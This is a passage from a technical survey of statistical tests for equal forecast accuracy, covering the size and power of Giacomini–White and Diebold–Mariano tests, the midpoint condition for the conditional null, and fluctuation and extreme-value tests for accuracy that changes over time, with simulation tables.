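| 25 | 7% | 4% | 3% | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| 175 | 9% | 6% | 3% | 19% | 9% | 5% |

Across all windows, the size for one-step forecasts ranged from 3% to 9%. It fell to 3% with 1,000 forecasts because the rule sets the bandwidth at 7, which leaves out most of the negative autocovariances. At longer horizons, overlapping forecasts add positive autocorrelation, and short records give noisy estimates of it, so the test over-rejects.

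Neither obvious fixed bandwidth solved the problem. When McCracken set the bandwidth to the forecast horizon, the size was better in small samples but poor in large ones, because the estimate left out too many autocovariances. When he set it to the window length, the size was worse in small samples and improved as P grew. That bandwidth also requires autocovariances that can't be computed if the window is longer than the record.

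Shin responded that the long-run variance may not need to be estimated accurately when the test uses fixed-b critical values or similar methods. Shin and Schor's simulations of the rolling design, described in the third section, support this. These methods work in that design because the dependence ends after R − 1 lags, but they need a record that is long compared with the estimation window.

### Power under the rolling scheme

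Because the null is true only for one window length, McCracken measured power as Shin and Schor later did, by setting μ for one window and forecasting with another. The expected differential is then 1/R₀ − 1/R, where R₀ is the window for which the null would be true and R is the window actually used. The table gives the rejection rates for one-step forecasts:

| R₀ (mean μ) | Window used | Expected differential | P = 25 | P = 175 | P = 1,000 |
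|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.200) | 75 | 0.027 | 8% | 5% | 41% |
| 25 (0.200) | 175 | 0.034 | 10% | 15% | 79% |
| 75 (0.115) | 25 | −0.027 | 9% | 15% | 51% |
| 75 (0.115) | 125 | 0.005 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 125 (0.089) | 175 | 0.002 | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 175 (0.076) | 25 | −0.034 | 10% | 23% | 82% |

With 175 or fewer forecasts, the test rarely rejects more than 20% of the time. Some rejection rates are lower than when the null is true. In the fifth row, for example, the test rejects 2% of the time with 1,000 forecasts, compared with 3% under a true null with a window of 125.

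Power is low in large part because the differences are small. In the first row, the expected differential is about 2 standard errors with 1,000 forecasts and 0.8 with 175. A test using the true long-run variance would reject about 51% of the time with 1,000 forecasts and 13% with 175, compared with the actual 41% and 5%. Estimating the variance accounts for some of the gap, but no test could reliably detect a difference of this size in a few decades of quarterly data.

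McCracken also varied the window under the fixed scheme, but those rejection rates are a poor measure of power, because a test that rejects a true null 70% of the time will also reject many false ones.

### The uncorrected statistic and skewed shocks

Giacomini and White's one-step conditional test divides by the ordinary variance, without a correction for autocorrelation. Zhu and Timmermann use this uncorrected statistic to test the unconditional null with a rolling window. In the same example of a zero forecast and a rolling average, the statistic converges to a normal distribution whose variance isn't 1.

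The variance depends on the window length and on the skewness and kurtosis of the shocks. For long windows, Zhu and Timmermann's formula gives a variance close to 1/2, but summing the autocovariances directly gives 2/3, which fits their simulations better. With mildly skewed shocks and a window of 30, their formula implies a size of 2.0%, while the direct sum implies 3.5%, the size they found in simulations with 20,000 forecasts. Under both calculations, the uncorrected test rejects too rarely when shocks are symmetric and the window is long.

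Skewness can reverse this. Suppose the shocks are usually small and positive but occasionally very negative, like the returns on an asset that sometimes crashes. In a crash, the rolling average has a larger loss than the zero forecast because it had been forecasting a positive value. The crash then stays in the window and distorts the next R averages. The losses in these periods move together, so the autocorrelation becomes positive and the uncorrected test rejects too often. For strongly skewed shocks, Zhu and Timmermann report a variance above 3 for the statistic.

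They generated such shocks by reversing the sign of a log-normal variable and standardising it. They then compared the uncorrected test, the Diebold–Mariano test with Newey–West standard errors, and a block-means test with two blocks. Each entry below gives the rejection rates of a true null for these three tests, in that order, in 10,000 samples at the 5% level:

| Skewness of the shocks | Window R | P = 100 | P = 20,000 |
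|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 3 | 9% / 9% / 5% | 10% / 5% / 5% |
| −1.8 | 30 | 4% / 6% / 5% | 3% / 4% / 5% |
| −6.2 | 3 | 26% / 20% / 6% | 24% / 7% / 5% |
| −6.2 | 30 | 10% / 12% / 5% | 12% / 9% / 5% |
| −33 | 3 | 53% / 46% / 12% | 42% / 23% / 7% |
| −33 | 30 | 27% / 27% / 7% | 47% / 24% / 6% |

Newey–West standard errors help when the skewness is moderate and there are many forecasts. Under the most skewed shocks, the test's size is still 46% with 100 forecasts and 23% with 20,000, even though a window of three observations produces only about three lags of autocorrelation.

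The bandwidth is therefore not the main problem in that row. The kurtosis of these shocks is about 10,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. All the moments are finite, so the large-sample theory eventually applies. In records of ordinary length, however, the test over-rejects because, as with infinite-variance losses, most records contain none of the crashes that account for most of the variance. The shocks in the last two rows are also extreme, so the first two rows, where the Newey–West test rejects at most 9% of the time, are a better guide for mildly skewed data.

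### Why two blocks have little power

The two-block test keeps its size close to 5% in most of these settings. Zhu and Timmermann prove that it is valid in large samples if the loss differential is stationary, has slightly more than two finite moments, and has dependence that fades fast enough.

The price is power. With two blocks, the estimate of spread has a single degree of freedom, and the 5% critical value of t(1) is 12.71. If b₁ and b₂ are the two block averages, the statistic simplifies to

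(b₁ + b₂) / |b₁ − b₂|

The statistic exceeds 12.71 in absolute value only if the two averages have the same sign and the larger is at most about 17% bigger than the smaller. If one method beats the other by 0.10 in the first half of the record and by 0.12 in the second, the statistic is 11, so the test does not reject.

If the true mean differential is 2.8 standard errors from zero, a test that used the true variance would detect it 80% of the time, while the two-block test would detect it about 17% of the time. Even at five standard errors, the two-block test would detect it only about 30% of the time. Using more blocks would restore much of the power, but each block must be long compared with the estimation window, or neighbouring block averages will be correlated. Zhu and Timmermann simulate only the two-block version and report only its size, not its power.

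### Expanding windows

The expanding scheme is the most common in Shin's count, but Giacomini and White's theory excludes it. In an example from Zhu and Timmermann, the series is pure noise with variance 1. One forecast is the average of all t observations so far, and the other is 1/√t. Both have an expected squared loss of 1 + 1/t in every period, so the null is true.

Successive averages share almost all their data, so if the estimated average is unusually far from zero early in the record, it tends to stay that way. The combined effect of this estimation error is about as large as that of the new shocks, however long the sample, and the effect isn't normally distributed. The uncorrected statistic therefore doesn't approach a standard normal distribution. With equal numbers of estimation observations and forecasts, the variance of its numerator is about 86% of what the sample variance implies.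 With ten times as many forecasts as estimation observations, it is about 69%.

In this example, the variance estimate is moderately too large, which is far less damaging than the divergence under the fixed scheme. For nested regressions with an expanding window, Clark and McCracken's bootstrap for equal finite-sample loss avoids the normal approximation.

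## Whether the conditional null can be true, and the power to reject it

Under the conditional null, the two forecasts have the same expected loss at every date, given what the forecaster knows. Zhu and Timmermann prove that few realistic forecasts can satisfy this null under squared loss. Testing a null that is nearly always false can be useful only if the test has enough power to reject it, and in McCracken's simulations the conditional test usually had little power.

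### The midpoint condition

The proof starts from the formula for the loss differential in one-step forecasts under squared loss:

d_{t+1} = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y_{t+1})

The forecaster already knows f₁ and f₂ in period t, so only the outcome is uncertain. If m_t is the expected outcome given F_t, then

E[d_{t+1} | F_t] = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2m_t)

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so when the forecasts differ, the null is true if and only if the expected outcome is exactly midway between them in every period, m_t = (f₁ + f₂)/2. A different forecast therefore cannot tie with the best possible one, because if f₁ equals m_t, f₂ must equal it too.

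Estimated coefficients make the condition harder to meet. Suppose y_{t+1} = ρy_t + ε_{t+1}, forecast 1 is ρ̂_t y_t with a coefficient estimated on a rolling window, and forecast 2 is zero. The midpoint of the forecasts is ρ̂_t y_t/2, so the null requires ρ̂_t = 2ρ in every period. This can't hold, because ρ is fixed and the estimate changes with each new observation. Zhu and Timmermann prove a similar result for autoregressions with any number of lags. The expected outcome can't always equal the midpoint, because it depends only on those lags, while the midpoint also depends on older observations through the estimates.

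### Outcomes that depend on data older than the window

Their second result applies even to forecasts without estimated coefficients. Two rolling-window forecasts and their midpoint depend only on the latest R observations. If the expected outcome also depends on older data, it can't equal the midpoint in every period, and the null is false. The result doesn't depend on the estimation method or on whether the series is stationary.

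Many common models have this kind of dependence. Suppose y_{t+1} = ε_{t+1} + 0.5ε_t. The forecaster doesn't observe ε_t but can work it out from past values of the series, which gives

m_t = 0.5y_t − 0.25y_{t−1} + 0.125y_{t−2} − …

The sum never ends, so no finite window contains all the relevant data. The same holds for models with unobserved components.

This objection can be trivial in practice. With a window of 25 observations, the first observation outside the window has a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the formula, so the null is false by too little for any test to detect. The objection about estimated coefficients matters more, because estimation error in short windows can be large.

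### A series for which the null is true

Zhu and Timmermann said in the first version of their paper that the null "cannot be valid" with a rolling window. In the later version, they say that it fails in many situations, and they include two exceptions that a referee suggested. In one exception, the series is again y_{t+1} = ρy_t + ε_{t+1}, and the forecasts are (ρ − δ)y_t and (ρ + δ)y_t, whose midpoint is the correct forecast ρy_t.

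McCracken constructed an exception with an estimated parameter. Forecast 1 is zero and forecast 2 is the average of the latest R observations. The midpoint is half that average, so McCracken made the series follow it:

y_{t+1} = (y_t + y_{t−1} + … + y_{t−R+1})/(2R) + ε_{t+1}

With R = 25, the series depends on its last 25 values, each with a coefficient of 0.02. With R = 1, the series is the ρ = 1/2 case from the section on the Giacomini–White tests. Under the fixed scheme, the null is true if the mean of the series after period R is half the average of the first R observations.

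In both designs, the behaviour of the series depends on the forecaster's choices. If the forecaster uses 26 observations instead of 25, the null becomes false. McCracken finds the examples strange and doubts that economic data ever behave this way. He couldn't find such an example for a broader set of regression models.

McCracken illustrates the problem with three banks. If Morgan Stanley forecasts monthly US inflation of 0.2% and J.P. Morgan forecasts 0.4%, the conditional null requires the expected rate to be exactly 0.3%, and it must equal the average of their forecasts every month. If the null also holds for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, Goldman's forecast must be 0.4%. The null can therefore hold for both pairs only if J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always make identical forecasts, even though all three banks could easily be equally accurate on average.

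The same argument applies to Borup and Thyrsgaard's joint test of several methods. Under squared loss, forecasts with equal expected loss are equally far from the expected outcome, and at most two different forecasts can be the same distance from it. The joint null for three or more methods that always make different forecasts is therefore never true under squared loss.

### Why test it anyway

Many null hypotheses are rarely exactly true, but the researcher can still treat equal conditional accuracy as a benchmark and ask whether the data show a departure from it. In their 2003 draft, Giacomini and White say they aim to choose the method that will perform better in the future. For that purpose, it matters whether known variables predict the loss differential, not whether the null is exactly true. Shin, discussing McCracken's 2019 working paper, also thinks the test makes sense for this question.

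This defence makes the test's usual standard errors harder to justify. The test checks only whether the products of the loss differential and a few instruments average zero, which can be true even when the full conditional null is false. But the test leaves out autocovariances beyond lag h − 1 because the full null implies that they are zero. If the researcher gives up the full null, the loss differentials can be autocorrelated at longer lags, and the usual standard errors may be wrong. Shin suggests regressing the loss differential on the instruments and using standard errors that allow for longer autocorrelation.

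Since the null is almost certainly false, a non-rejection shows only that the test didn't find a difference, not that the two methods are equally accurate. McCracken accepts that the null may not hold in practice but argues that the test then needs substantial power.

### Size and power in McCracken's simulations

McCracken simulated the rolling design with 5,000 samples per setting and a nominal level of 5%. One version of the test uses a constant as its only instrument, and the other adds the latest available loss differential. For one-step forecasts, both use the ordinary variance. For longer horizons, they use the Bartlett estimator with Newey and West's rule for the bandwidth. The table gives the size across windows of 25 to 175 observations:

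| Horizon | Instruments | P = 25 | P = 175 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 5–7% | 4–6% | 5% |
| 1 | Constant and differential | 11% | 6–7% | 5% |
| 3 | Constant | 12–14% | 7–8% | 6–7% |
| 3 | Constant and differential | 24–26% | 12–13% | 8–9% |
| 12 | Constant | 17–19% | 8–10% | 7–8% |
| 12 | Constant and differential | 37–41% | 11–13% | 8–9% |

In the worst case, 25 twelve-step forecasts leave only 13 products, because the latest loss differential that can serve as an instrument is from twelve periods earlier. The bandwidth rule then gives M = 3, although the null allows autocorrelation up to lag 11. Shin reran the working paper's experiments with fixed-smoothing and related methods and found that these methods could remove most of the size distortion.

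The test with a lagged differential also over-rejects if its variance estimate ignores changing volatility, as discussed in the section on the Giacomini–White tests. In this design, the differential under the null is 2aε_{t+1}, where a is the average of the latest R observations. The differential is therefore more volatile when a is far from zero, and this volatility lasts for many periods because a changes slowly.

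To measure power, McCracken again built the series for one window length, R₀, and made the forecasts with another, R. The table gives rejection rates for one-step forecasts. In each cell, the first number is for the constant alone and the second is for both instruments.

| Window in the series (R₀) | Window used (R) | P = 25 | P = 175 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 175 | 14% / 17% | 14% / 15% | 12% / 14% |
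| 75 | 25 | 7% / 12% | 15% / 13% | 49% / 40% |
| 75 | 175 | 8% / 12% | 8% / 9% | 7% / 6% |
| 125 | 25 | 7% / 12% | 17% / 14% | 68% / 58% |
| 175 | 25 | 7% / 12% | 20% / 16% | 77% / 67% |
| 175 | 125 | 7% / 11% | 6% / 7% | 9% / 8% |

At all three horizons, the test with only a constant rejected at most 26% of the time with 175 or fewer forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, its rejection rate ranged from 5%, no higher than under a true null, to 80%. The rate was high only when the forecaster used 25 observations and the series depended on a much longer window.

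The algebra of the design explains most of this. Let a₀ be the average over the window in the series and a the average over the window the forecaster uses. The expected outcome is a₀/2 and the forecasts are zero and a, so

E[d_{t+1} | F_t] = a(a₀ − a)

Both averages are usually close to zero, so this product is small. With R₀ = 175 and R = 25, its mean is −0.034, while the differential has a standard deviation of about 0.43. That mean is about one standard error from zero with 175 forecasts and 2.5 standard errors with 1,000, so a test using the true variance would reject about 18% of the time with 175 forecasts and 71% with 1,000. The simulated rates are 20% and 77%. With R₀ = 25 and R = 175, the product's mean is only about −0.003, because an average over many observations has little estimation error and so adds little to the loss.

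Most of the low power therefore comes from the small differences in accuracy, and a better variance estimate would not fix it. The simulations show that the test can't identify the wrong window length in samples of the size most macroeconomists have, but not that it misses large differences.

With 1,000 forecasts, adding the second instrument reduced power in five of the six cases in the table. With 25 forecasts, it raised rejection rates by a similar amount whether the null was true or false. The second instrument greatly increased power in another experiment, in which McCracken made one-step forecasts of series built for three-step and twelve-step forecasts. These series have autocorrelated shocks, which made each differential similar to the last. With 75 forecasts, the test with both instruments rejected 78% to 92% of the time, compared with 13% to 22% for the constant alone.

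### How the instrument determines power

Zhu and Timmermann use the midpoint condition to build another test. Let ξ be the error of the average forecast:

ξ_{t+1} = y_{t+1} − (f₁ + f₂)/2

If the forecasts differ, the conditional null is true exactly when ξ_{t+1} has mean zero given F_t. A researcher can therefore multiply ξ by an instrument and test whether the product has mean zero, as Giacomini and White do with the loss differential.

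To compare the two tests, they return to the case where y_{t+1} = ρy_t + ε_{t+1}, forecast 1 is y_t and forecast 2 is zero. The null is true if ρ = 1/2. They use the average forecast, y_t/2, as the instrument in both tests. The expected products, given y_t, are:

| Test | Expected product |
|---|---|
| Giacomini–White | ½(1 − 2ρ)y_t³ |
| Average forecast | −¼(1 − 2ρ)y_t² |

If the shocks have a symmetric distribution, y_t is as likely to be 2 as −2, so y_t³ averages zero. The products in the Giacomini–White test then average zero whatever the value of ρ, and the test has no power against values of ρ near 1/2. The average-forecast test can detect the difference because y_t² is never negative. With ρ = 0.4 and 400 forecasts, it rejects roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for the Giacomini–White test.

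The comparison depends on the instrument, as Zhu and Timmermann acknowledge. The loss differential is related to the error of the average forecast by

d_{t+1} = −2(f₁ − f₂)ξ_{t+1}

In this example f₁ − f₂ is y_t, so d_{t+1} = −2y_t ξ_{t+1}. With a constant as the instrument, the Giacomini–White test averages d_{t+1}. The average-forecast test with the instrument y_t/2 averages ½y_t ξ_{t+1}, which equals −¼d_{t+1}. Dividing by the standard error removes the difference in scale, so the two statistics differ only in sign. Giacomini and White's original test with a constant therefore has the same power as the new test.

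For any pair of forecasts under squared loss, using an instrument z in the Giacomini–White test is equivalent to using (f₁ − f₂)z in the average-forecast test, so choosing between the tests amounts to choosing an instrument. It is sensible to include a constant in z, since without it the Giacomini–White test can miss even a difference in average accuracy.

Zhu and Timmermann applied both tests to US monthly inflation and quarterly GDP growth, using data from 1947 to 2022. One forecast was a constant mean and the other an autoregression with four lags, both estimated on a ten-year rolling window. They used two instruments, and the critical values for the 5% level are ±1.96:

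| Instrument | Inflation, Giacomini–White | Inflation, average forecast | GDP, Giacomini–White | GDP, average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest error of the average forecast | 1.45 | 4.56 | 0.24 | 2.27 |
| Previous gap between the forecasts | −1.09 | 6.18 | −1.30 | 1.22 |

The average-forecast test rejects in three of the four cases and the Giacomini–White test in none. The null is almost certainly false here, so the non-rejections are probably failures to detect a difference. But Zhu and Timmermann don't report the Giacomini–White test with a constant, the usual choice, so the application doesn't show that the new test is better than the standard one.

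A rejection by the average-forecast test shows that the average forecast makes predictable errors, but it also doesn't directly show which forecast is better. If a researcher expects the average to be too low next period, the higher of the two forecasts has the lower expected loss. If the researcher expects it to be too high, the lower forecast does. The preferred method can therefore change from one period to the next.

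Power also depends on how often the differences occur. In simulations in *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025), the accuracy of two methods depended on which of two states the economy was in. The Wald test lost power when the large difference occurred in the rarer state, with probability 0.3, and the difference in the other state was small. Suppose there are 100 forecasts and the differential in one state has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected differential in that state is 4.2 standard errors from zero if the state covers 70 periods, but only 2.7 if it covers 30.

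### Short samples

Acedański's *Finite sample properties of the Conditional Predictive Ability test* simulates samples of 30 to 120 forecasts, a typical length for Polish economic data. It draws two series of normal forecast errors directly, without specifying an outcome or forecasting methods. If the errors are independent over time and have equal variances, the null is true, because the sum of the two errors is then unrelated to the gap between the forecasts. The error of the average forecast is therefore unpredictable.

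The table gives the size of the unconditional test at a nominal 5% level. The correlation is between the two forecasts' errors.

| Forecast errors | Correlation | P = 30 | P = 60 | P = 90 | P = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not autocorrelated | 0 | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Not autocorrelated | 0.95 | 5.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Autocorrelated | 0 | 31.4% | 27.2% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Autocorrelated | 0.95 | 10.6% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

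Without autocorrelation, the conditional version had almost the same size and power. With autocorrelated errors, the test over-rejected even though it used the Bartlett estimator with an automatic bandwidth. Acedański used the standard large-sample critical values, so the fixed-smoothing corrections from the third section might have reduced the over-rejection.

Power depended heavily on the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. When the errors were uncorrelated, a test at the 10% level with 90 or more forecasts rejected nearly every time only if one error's standard deviation was about 50% larger than the other's. With 30 forecasts, it had to be twice as large. When the correlation was 0.95, a difference of about 10% was enough with 90 or more forecasts, and about 25% with 30.

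This is because shared surprises cancel in the loss differential. If two normal errors have variance 1 and correlation r, their squared-error differential has variance 4(1 − r²). The variance is 4 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.39 when r = 0.95, so detecting the same average difference takes only about a tenth as many forecasts in the second case. This helps in applied work because competing forecasts of the same series usually have similar errors.

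Autocorrelation reduced power as well as distorting size. With 30 forecasts and two unrelated error series, one with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, the unconditional test rejected only about 70% of the time at the 10% level, although that coefficient more than doubles the standard deviation of that series' errors. The 70% rejection rate overstates the test's power, because its size in short autocorrelated samples was about 40%. Acedański recommends the 10% level for short samples and the conditional test if the errors are autocorrelated, although the conditional test performed only slightly better.

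### Outcomes measured with error

The outcome itself may be measured with error. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, and nobody observes a stock's true volatility. Hoga and Dimitriadis, in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, study the effect of testing forecasts against a noisy measurement instead of the true value.

Under squared loss, noise that averages zero given what the forecaster knew lowers power but leaves the null hypothesis unchanged, as discussed in the section on the Giacomini–White tests. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that such noise leaves the null unchanged only for the Bregman class, the loss functions whose differential is linear in the outcome. These loss functions are suitable for forecasts of the mean. Absolute loss, which is suitable for forecasts of the median, is not in the class. This may be surprising because the median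 is usually less sensitive than the mean to errors in the data.

They confirmed this with simulations. The series was y_t = 0.8 + 0.2y_{t−1} + ε_t. Forecast 1 was the correct expected value plus random noise, and forecast 2 left out the 0.8. The instruments were a constant and the previous measured outcome. Under squared loss with 50 to 500 forecasts, the test's size was approximately right at every level of measurement noise. Power fell as the measurement noise increased, and when its variance was two to five times that of the series, the test rejected little more often than under the null.

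Under absolute loss, the test over-rejected a true null and lost power when forecast 1 was better, and both problems grew with the sample size. The simulations used 5,000 to 20,000 forecasts because the distortion was small. Noise with half the variance of the series shifted the expected loss differential from zero to 0.005. Sampling error would hide a difference of that size in a few hundred forecasts, so these problems mainly matter for long financial records or noisier data.

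This design also shows how hard it is to satisfy the full conditional null. If n is the noise in forecast 1, the expected squared-loss differential given the forecasts is n² − 0.64. When n has variance 0.64, the differential averages zero and is unrelated to the instruments, but in almost every period one forecast has a lower expected loss. The simulation therefore satisfies the moment conditions used in the test but not the full null.

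Hoga and Dimitriadis then compared forecasts of US GDP growth for the same quarter made at different times. A forecast made one quarter ahead uses more information than one made four quarters ahead, so it should be better. Their data cover 1985 to 2019, and they used both the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. The table gives the p-values for squared loss with a constant as the instrument, using either the first published GDP figures or the latest revised ones:

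| Horizons compared | Fed staff, first figures | Fed staff, latest figures | Survey, first figures | Survey, latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 quarters | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| 1 and 4 quarters | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| 2 and 4 quarters | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.091 |

The latest figures, which are probably more accurate, gave a lower p-value in every comparison, as the theory predicts. Adding a lagged loss differential as a second instrument raised all twelve p-values, to between 0.129 and 0.374. The forecasts made closer to the quarter had the lower average loss in every case, but none of the comparisons, including others that used different measures of GDP, rejected the null at the 5% level, even with up to 139 quarters of data and a clear reason to expect one forecast to be better.

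## Accuracy differences that change over time

The Diebold–Mariano test and the unconditional Giacomini–White test assess only the average loss differential, so they can miss differences that cancel out or last only briefly. Suppose 100 independent loss differentials each have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0.5 in the first 50 periods and −0.5 in the last 50. Forecast 2 is better in the first half and forecast 1 in the second. The expected average is 3.5 standard errors from zero in each half, but zero over all 100 periods.

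Averaging over the full record dilutes a short episode of unequal accuracy. If the expected differential is 1.5 for five periods and zero for the other 95, the average over those five periods is about 3.4 standard errors from zero, but the average over all 100 is only 0.75. The test then detects the difference about 12% of the time.

Rossi points out in a survey that changes in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance, so researchers should look at the losses themselves.

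### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed testing the average differential over a window that moves through the record. For every run of w consecutive forecasts, the researcher computes

F = (sum of the w differentials) / (σ̂√w)

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance from all P differentials. The test rejects if the largest absolute value of F exceeds a critical value. A plot of F also shows when each forecast was ahead.

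The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero in every period. In the large-sample theory, the window is a constant share s of the record, so w = sP, and the largest absolute value of F converges to

the maximum of |W(u + s) − W(u)| / √s, for u from 0 to 1 − s

where W is a Brownian motion. Each F is approximately standard normal, but the largest of many is usually well above a single one. With s = 0.3, the 5% critical value is therefore 3.01 instead of 1.96.

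In the first example, a window of 30 forecasts entirely within one half has an expected F of 2.74 or −2.74. If the researcher knew the true variance, |F| would exceed 3.01 in at least one of two such windows, one from each half, about 63% of the time.

A window much longer than the episode dilutes it, while a very short window makes the large-sample theory less accurate. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, note that Giacomini and Rossi's simulations showed distorted size at s = 0.1 and lower power at larger values.

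### Power that falls as the difference grows

The researcher doesn't know the true variance, and the estimate treats a change in the mean as autocorrelation. In the first example, neighbouring differentials are usually on the same side of the overall average, so their estimated autocovariances are positive even though the shocks are independent. If δ is the expected differential in the first half and −δ in the second, the Bartlett estimate with M = 4 is about 1 + 3.85δ² instead of 1. The table shows the effect on a window of 30 forecasts within one half, treating the variance estimate as fixed at that value:

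| δ | Expected size of F | Standard deviation of F | Chance that this window exceeds 3.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.71 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.49 | 0.45 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 8 | 2.79 | 0.06 | 0.02% |

As δ grows, the numerator and denominator of F grow together and F approaches 2.79, which is below the critical value. A very large reversal in accuracy is therefore harder to detect than a moderate one.

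Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, showed this problem in Giacomini and Rossi's own simulation design. One forecast was zero, and the other came from a regression on one predictor whose coefficient jumped partway through the record. When the jump came two thirds of the way through and the window covered 30% of the record, the fluctuation test's power rose with the size of the jump to about 85%, then fell to about 70% for larger jumps. With a 70% window, power never rose much above 15%.

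Giacomini and Rossi reported much better power because they used the sample variance, which assumes that the differentials have no autocorrelation. Using the sample variance isn't a safe way to increase power. When Martins and Perron simulated differentials with an autocorrelation of 0.75 and used a bandwidth of 2, all the tests had a size of about 70%.

They recommend two existing tests for changes in a mean. The sup-Wald test splits the record at each date in its middle 70% in turn, measures how much better two means fit than one, and takes the largest improvement. The UDmax test allows up to five changes. Both estimate the variance after allowing for the changes, so a large shift doesn't inflate it. The power of UDmax rose quickly to 100% in every design, while that of the sup-Wald test levelled off below 100% in some designs.

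These tests can't detect a constant difference in accuracy, because their null hypothesis is that the expected differential is constant, whether or not it is zero. Martins and Perron therefore suggest using the Giacomini–White test if the first test doesn't reject. They put the size of this two-step procedure at just under 5%, but that counts only false rejections in the second step. Adding the 5% from the first step gives almost 10% if the tests are independent. Running each test at the 2.5% level would bring the total to about 5%.

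Their application compares exchange-rate forecasts based on interest-rate differences with a forecast of no change. For the pound, using loss differentials with the Clark–West adjustment, both tests rejected constant relative accuracy at the 1% level and placed the change in September 1990. The interest-rate model did better before that date, but its Clark–West statistic for those years was only 0.33, so the evidence that relative accuracy changed was much stronger than the evidence that the model ever beat the no-change forecast.

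A researcher may also want to know only which forecast was better on average. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, let the expected differential vary under the null as long as it averages zero over the record. The first example then satisfies the null, but with M = 4 the inflated variance estimate lowers the size of the Diebold–Mariano test from 5% to about 0.6%. They prove that the size falls to zero in large samples and that the test can also lose power. They correct this by subtracting a smoothed local average from each differential before estimating the long-run variance. This restores the correct large-sample size and the usual power whether or not the mean changes.

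### Very short windows and unknown models

Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, keep the fluctuation statistic but use a window whose share of the P forecasts shrinks to zero as P grows. Their rule of thumb is a window of w = 0.3 × P^0.65 forecasts, rounded down, which gives 5 for P = 100, 9 for P = 200 and 14 for P = 400.

With such short windows, the record contains many that don't overlap, and their F values are nearly independent. The largest absolute F therefore behaves like the maximum of many independent normal variables, which extreme-value theory describes. Let F_max be the largest absolute F and let ℓ = P/w − 1. The scaling constants are

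a = √(2 ln ℓ) and b = a − (ln ln ℓ − ln π)/(2a)

Under the null, the probability that a(F_max − b) is at most x approaches exp(−2e^(−x)). This is a Gumbel distribution, and the 2 appears because the largest F can be positive or negative. The 5% critical value is −ln(−½ ln 0.95) = 3.66, so the test rejects if F_max is above b + 3.66/a. (Standard extreme-value theory gives the last term of b the opposite sign. The term is at most about 0.05 in size for records of 50 to 400 forecasts, so this hardly matters there.)

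For P = 200 and w = 9, ℓ is 21.2, a is 2.47 and b is 2.48, so the threshold for F_max is 3.96. For F_max to reach this threshold, some run of nine forecasts must have an average differential of at least 1.32σ̂. If the differentials average that much for nine periods and zero otherwise, the average over the full record is only 0.84 standard errors from zero.

The short window also removes the effect of estimation error. The null concerns population-level loss, and West's correction for estimated parameters requires the model, the estimation method and the estimation sample, which professional forecasters rarely disclose. Under the fixed scheme, as shown earlier, estimation error contributes to the full-record statistic in proportion to √(P/R), which doesn't shrink if P and R grow together. In a window of w forecasts, the contribution shrinks because it is proportional to √(w/R).

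In the earlier linex example with P = R, estimation error under the fixed scheme raised the variance from 2.08 to 2.50. In a window of nine forecasts with R = 200, the increase is 0.42 × 9/200, or about 0.02.

Because the test uses the maximum over many windows, the estimation error must be small in all of them. Demetrescu and colleagues require the largest gap between the estimated forecast and the ideal one to shrink faster than 1/(a√w). They prove that the Gumbel limit then holds without knowledge of the model. A slowly converging method, such as the Lasso, can meet the condition if the window is short enough. The proof doesn't cover nested models.

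### Size and power in simulations

Demetrescu and colleagues simulated 2,500 samples per setting and tested at the 5% level under squared loss. They compared two equally good predictors whose coefficients they estimated on an expanding sample. Estimation error has no large-sample effect on the Diebold–Mariano test with least squares, but it does with instrumental variables, a method for predictors that are correlated with the regression error. In a third design, they used the Lasso for one forecast and ridge regression, which also shrinks coefficients, for the other. The table shows the size for R = 100:

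| Estimation method | P | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation, window 0.4P | Fluctuation, short window | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| Least squares | 300 | 4.6% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 7.4% |
| Instrumental variables | 100 | 35.2% | 24.8% | 18.0% | 9.2% |
| Instrumental variables | 300 | 45.6% | 41.8% | 25.3% | 15.1% |
| Lasso and ridge | 100 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
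| Lasso and ridge | 300 | 23.2% | 14.9% | 19.2% | 12.1% |

The last two columns use the same statistic and the same short windows, so the Gumbel test has the smaller size only because its critical value is larger. That test still over-rejects when P is large relative to R, with a size of 18.9% in the worst case (instrumental variables, R = 50 and P = 300). With the true coefficients in place of the estimated ones in the instrumental-variables design, its size was between 2.4% and 4.4%.

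For the power simulations, they returned to least squares and made one predictor useless for all or part of the record. These rejection rates, again for R = 100, are not size-corrected:

| When the forecasts differ | P | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation, window 0.4P | Fluctuation, short window | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 100 | 95.3% | 63.5% | 48.3% | 29.7% |
| Throughout | 400 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 71.5% |
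| Last 10% | 100 | 6.2% | 3.1% | 12.8% | 6.0% |
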